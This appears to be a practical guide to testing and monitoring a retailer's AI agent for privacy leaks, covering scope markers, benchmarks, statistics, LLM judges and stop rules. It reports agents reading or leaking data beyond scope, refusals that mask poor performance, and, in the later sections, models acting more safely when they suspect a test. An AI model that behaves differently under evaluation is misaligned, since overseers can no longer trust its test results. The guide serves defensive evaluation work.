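For a task such as "Why did 40 refunds go out twice last week?", the team plants the cause, so it knows the right answer. It then writes queries that find the answer with as little personal data as possible, and sets the minimum scope before the agent runs. If it waited, it might widen the scope to excuse whatever the agent had read.

Two scripts can check the test before any model takes it. One runs the narrow queries and should reach the right answer without returning any out-of-scope marker. The other selects every column and should trigger the marker search. If it doesn't, the search is broken, and a clean result wouldn't show that the agent stayed within scope. Zhang and colleagues checked their tools in a similar way, confirming that the narrow request returned enough for the task and nothing on the out-of-scope list.

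Some tasks can be completed with any of several narrow sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's email, calendars and files. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks, no single set of permissions was smallest, and the alternatives allowed different operations. For Google's services, the share was 3.2%. The team should list every narrow set it can find, or the test will penalise a careful agent for choosing one that isn't listed.

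Test tasks should include conditions in which agents tend to overreach, such as vague requests, failing tools and users who don't reply. Some should contain planted instructions or two customers with the same name. Others should require the agent to use personal data, such as writing a letter with the right name and amount, so that an agent that withholds everything fails.

### Run the agent and search each place separately

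The test has to run the model in the same program, and with the same prompt, tools and permissions, as the agent the retailer plans to release. When Guo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, its leak rate was 11 percentage points higher. A vendor's score for the model alone is a weak guide to how the retailer's agent will behave.

The program around the agent records every tool call, including its arguments and complete result. The arguments help locate the fault. If the agent requested four fields and received 24, the developers need to repair the tool. If it requested all 24, they need to restrict what it can request.

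After each run, a script searches four places:

| Place | What counts as a failure | What to repair first |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | A marker from outside the minimum scope | Permissions and tools |
| Answers, messages and outgoing tool arguments | A marker that this recipient should not receive | Templates and recipient rules |
| Memory and saved files | A marker that the task gave no reason to keep | Rules for saving |
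| Technical logs | A marker outside the restricted tables | Tracing settings |

One combined score would hide these differences. An agent might share nothing improperly while its tracing tool saves every customer record the agent reads, and a better prompt would not stop the tool from saving them.

Exact search works well on tool results because a database usually returns values unchanged. But a query can reformat a birth date or return only the year, so the script should search for common variants and check which columns the query used.

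### Score success and exposure together

Suppose the team runs 200 different tasks once each and counts a run as exposed if any out-of-scope marker appears in a tool result:

| | Exposed | Not exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 11 | 149 | 160 |
| Task failed | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The exposure rate is 12 out of 200, or 6.0%. Among successful runs it is 11 out of 160, or 6.9%. Like the rate *PrivacyPeek* gives for completed tasks, the second figure excludes refusals, which can make an agent look more careful than it is.

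Memory tests have the same problem. In *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory systems, an agent without memory leaked private details in under 3% of tasks, but it also left out most of the details it should have included. One memory system leaked in 57.61% of tasks. Adding a check that released sensitive memories only when the task clearly needed them reduced that to 31.82%, but also made the system less helpful.

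The team can also report the share of runs that succeeded without exposure, here 149 out of 200, or 74.5%. If a stricter prompt cut exposures to four but also cut successes to 90, that share would fall to at most 45%, and the retailer would have to decide whether the agent was still worth using.

### How much 200 runs can establish

Another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 12 exposures. The Wilson interval, which both Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues use, gives a range for the underlying rate. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

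```
range = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

If an agent exposes data in 12 of 200 test runs, or 6%, the 95% confidence interval for its true exposure rate is about 3.5% to 10.2%, which is between one run in 29 and one in 10. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many runs. With 48 exposures in 800 runs, the interval would be 4.6% to 7.9%.

A perfect score leaves doubt too. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no exposures in 300 runs would be:

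```
0.99^300 = 4.9%
```

If an agent exposes nothing in 300 test runs, its exposure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a year would cause 100 exposures a year. It would take about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Running 40 tasks five times each also gives 200 runs, but a badly designed task may fail all five times, which would make the range too narrow. Repetition is still useful for finding faults. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 49.4% to 68.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, and by 4 to 19 percentage points across all the agents they tested. The team should report the result of the first run separately from the result of all five, since the first shows how often a task fails in a single run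 and the second shows how often it fails at least once in five.

### What the published benchmarks measure

The retailer can save work by borrowing tasks and scoring methods from existing benchmarks, but each covers only part of what its agent does:

| Benchmark | Reading | Outgoing text | Messages between agents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrivacyPeek* | Yes | Final answer | No | No |
| *AgentSCOPE* | Yes | Final message | No | No |
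| *AgentLeak* | Recorded, no rate given | Final answer | Yes | Shared memory |
| *AgentDAM* | No | Yes | No | No |
| *AgentCIBench* | No | Yes | No | No |
| *AgentCIScope* | Recorded, not counted as a fault | Yes | No | No |
| *CIMemories* | No | Yes | No | Use of stored facts |
| *HEAMS* | No | Yes | No | Use of stored facts |

None of them gives a leak rate for technical logs, although *AgentLeak* can record them.

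In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests one agent across a database, a document collection, tools, memory and messages to other agents under a single privacy policy. An agent can therefore pass a separate test for each of these and still leak data along a path that connects them.

For example, the retailer's agent might read a customer's address in October to check for duplicate accounts, then save it in a note. In November, a second agent finds the note and copies the address into a ticket that 200 employees can open. A reading test would find no fault in October, because the address was in scope. If a test of outgoing text started with an empty memory, it would also miss the problem in November, because the note would not be there to copy.

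*AgentCIScope*, which appeared in October, comes closer. Its tasks combine 11 applications, such as email, calendars and a customer database, and it bases its rules on seven privacy laws. But it counts only information that reaches a forbidden recipient, so it would miss the unnecessary note and any excess reading.

A general benchmark of this kind is hard to build because organisations have different systems and policies. The retailer's job is easier because it needs to test only its own. It can write one policy that lists where each field may go, run the October and November tasks in sequence without clearing the memory, and search every data store for the markers after each task. Because each marker is unique, the retailer will be able to trace the address from the database to the note and then to the ticket.

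### Where scores mislead

Exact search misses most leaks in text that an agent writes itself, because agents paraphrase. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, adding a language model as a judge raised the share of leaks found to 93.4%.

The judge also raised false alarms. The full method wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean passages in a test where about half the passages contained leaks. When leaks are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If the retailer applied a judge with the same error rates to 200 answers, 12 of which contained a leak, the judge would correctly flag about 11 and wrongly flag about nine of the other 188. The measured leak rate would be 10% instead of 6%, and nearly half the flagged answers would be clean.

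Other judges err the other way, by missing leaks. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, the judge agreed with the human consensus in 88% of cases, and 38 of its 43 errors were missed leaks. The retailer should therefore have someone check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The check is quicker if the judge has to quote the leaked words and name the recipient. Goel and Gurevych count a judge's finding only if the agent's text supports it.

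People disagree as well, often about what the recipient needs. Guo and colleagues had a person review the labels for 50 tasks. The reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels marking information as protected. But the reviewer thought hotel staff could reasonably receive some of a guest's preferences, and saw no reason for a bank manager to learn the purpose of a withdrawal. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, also warn that differing opinions about a task can make human and automated scores inconsistent.

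Two people at the retailer should label each task independently. If they disagree, the workflow owner can settle the question in the written policy, or the team can leave the item out of the score. The labels can then be given to the judge as a guide. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges given human labels agreed more with one another and with carefully checked answers.

A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, checked the models' written reasoning for this suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the rest, and two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected one. The suspicion may not have caused these differences, since the episodes could have differed in other ways.

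*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Adding or removing written suspicions had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. The retailer therefore can't correct its score by a fixed amount, but it can compare how many rows and columns the agent reads in tests and in live tasks of the same type. If the agent reads much more in live tasks, the test score is probably too low.

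Such a gap could also arise because real records are messier. Invented customers tend to have complete addresses, consistent spellings and short, tidy notes, while real ones have duplicate accounts, empty fields, passport numbers in the wrong column and ten years of abbreviations. An agent may open more records to make sense of these problems. Someone with access to the live database can measure how common each problem is, and the team can reproduce the same proportions in invented data, though that data will still lack any problems nobody thought to measure.

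Finally, a test inflates the rate when its tasks are designed to tempt the agent, as they are in many published benchmarks. If the retailer uses mostly such tasks, it should also test the agent on a sample of questions that managers actually ask, and report the two rates separately.

### Watching the agent after release

Some faults will appear only when the agent uses live records. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends releasing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because nobody can test every outcome in advance. The retailer could start by giving one finance team a read-only agent, and let the agent write to customers only after some months without serious faults.

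There is no settled method for monitoring after release. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this monitoring a crucial practice, but practitioners quoted in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly ask for guidance on how to do it.

A monthly review of 50 randomly chosen runs is a reasonable start. The reviewer compares the access log with the approved scope and reads the text the agent sent. Because the review also uses personal data, the reviewer should open a customer's record only if the log and the text leave doubt. Runs that set off an alarm need review too, but the team should count them in the estimated rate only if they are in the random sample.

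The retailer can also place a few invented customers in the live database. They have no orders or refunds, so a properly limited refund query will never return them. If one of their names appears in a tool result or a ticket, the agent has probably read more records than it needed. The finance team has to know about them so it can exclude them from customer counts.

### Testing again when something changes

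The team should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools, permissions or database schema. If the vendor allows it, the retailer should lock the exact model version so that an update can't take effect before the team has tested it.

A change meant to improve an agent can make it more likely to share private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that extra training that looked harmless could weaken a model's judgement about what to share. In one example, a model trained to be more helpful brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

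Comparing the old and new versions task by task reveals more than comparing their overall rates. Suppose the old model exposes data in 12 of the 200 tasks and the new one in 20. Ten tasks fail with both models, two fail only with the old one and ten fail only with the new one. If the models were equally good, the 12 tasks on which they differ would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. The overall rates might not show this difference, because their Wilson intervals overlap. The task-by-task result is a good reason to delay the new model and examine the ten new failures.

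Every fault found in live use should become a new test task with invented data. The team should also keep some tasks it never uses while adjusting the prompt, or the agent may improve only on the tasks the team has seen.

### When to stop the agent

The retailer should decide what will stop the agent before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. Some events should stop it at once, such as a customer's details reaching an unapproved outsider or a query to the payroll during a refund investigation. Smaller faults need a threshold. Suppose the retailer has accepted that 1% of runs may include some minor excess reading. The table shows how often different rules would stop the agent after a review of 50 runs:

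| Stop after | If the true rate is 1% | If the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more exposures | 39% of reviews | 95% of reviews |
| 2 or more exposures | 9% of reviews | 81% of reviews |
| 3 or more exposures | 1% of reviews | 58% of reviews |

Stopping after two exposures seems a sensible compromise. With monthly reviews, it would cause about one unnecessary stop a year and usually catch a rise to 6% in the first month. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error but take more of the reviewers' time.

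The retailer also needs a threshold for the share of tasks the agent completes. If that share suddenly falls, employees may export customer lists and do the work by hand, which could expose more data than the agent did.

Someone has to be able to stop the agent, including at night. The team can rehearse this on the test copy by starting a run that tries to open the payroll, then checking that the program ends the run, suspends the agent's login and reaches the person on duty.
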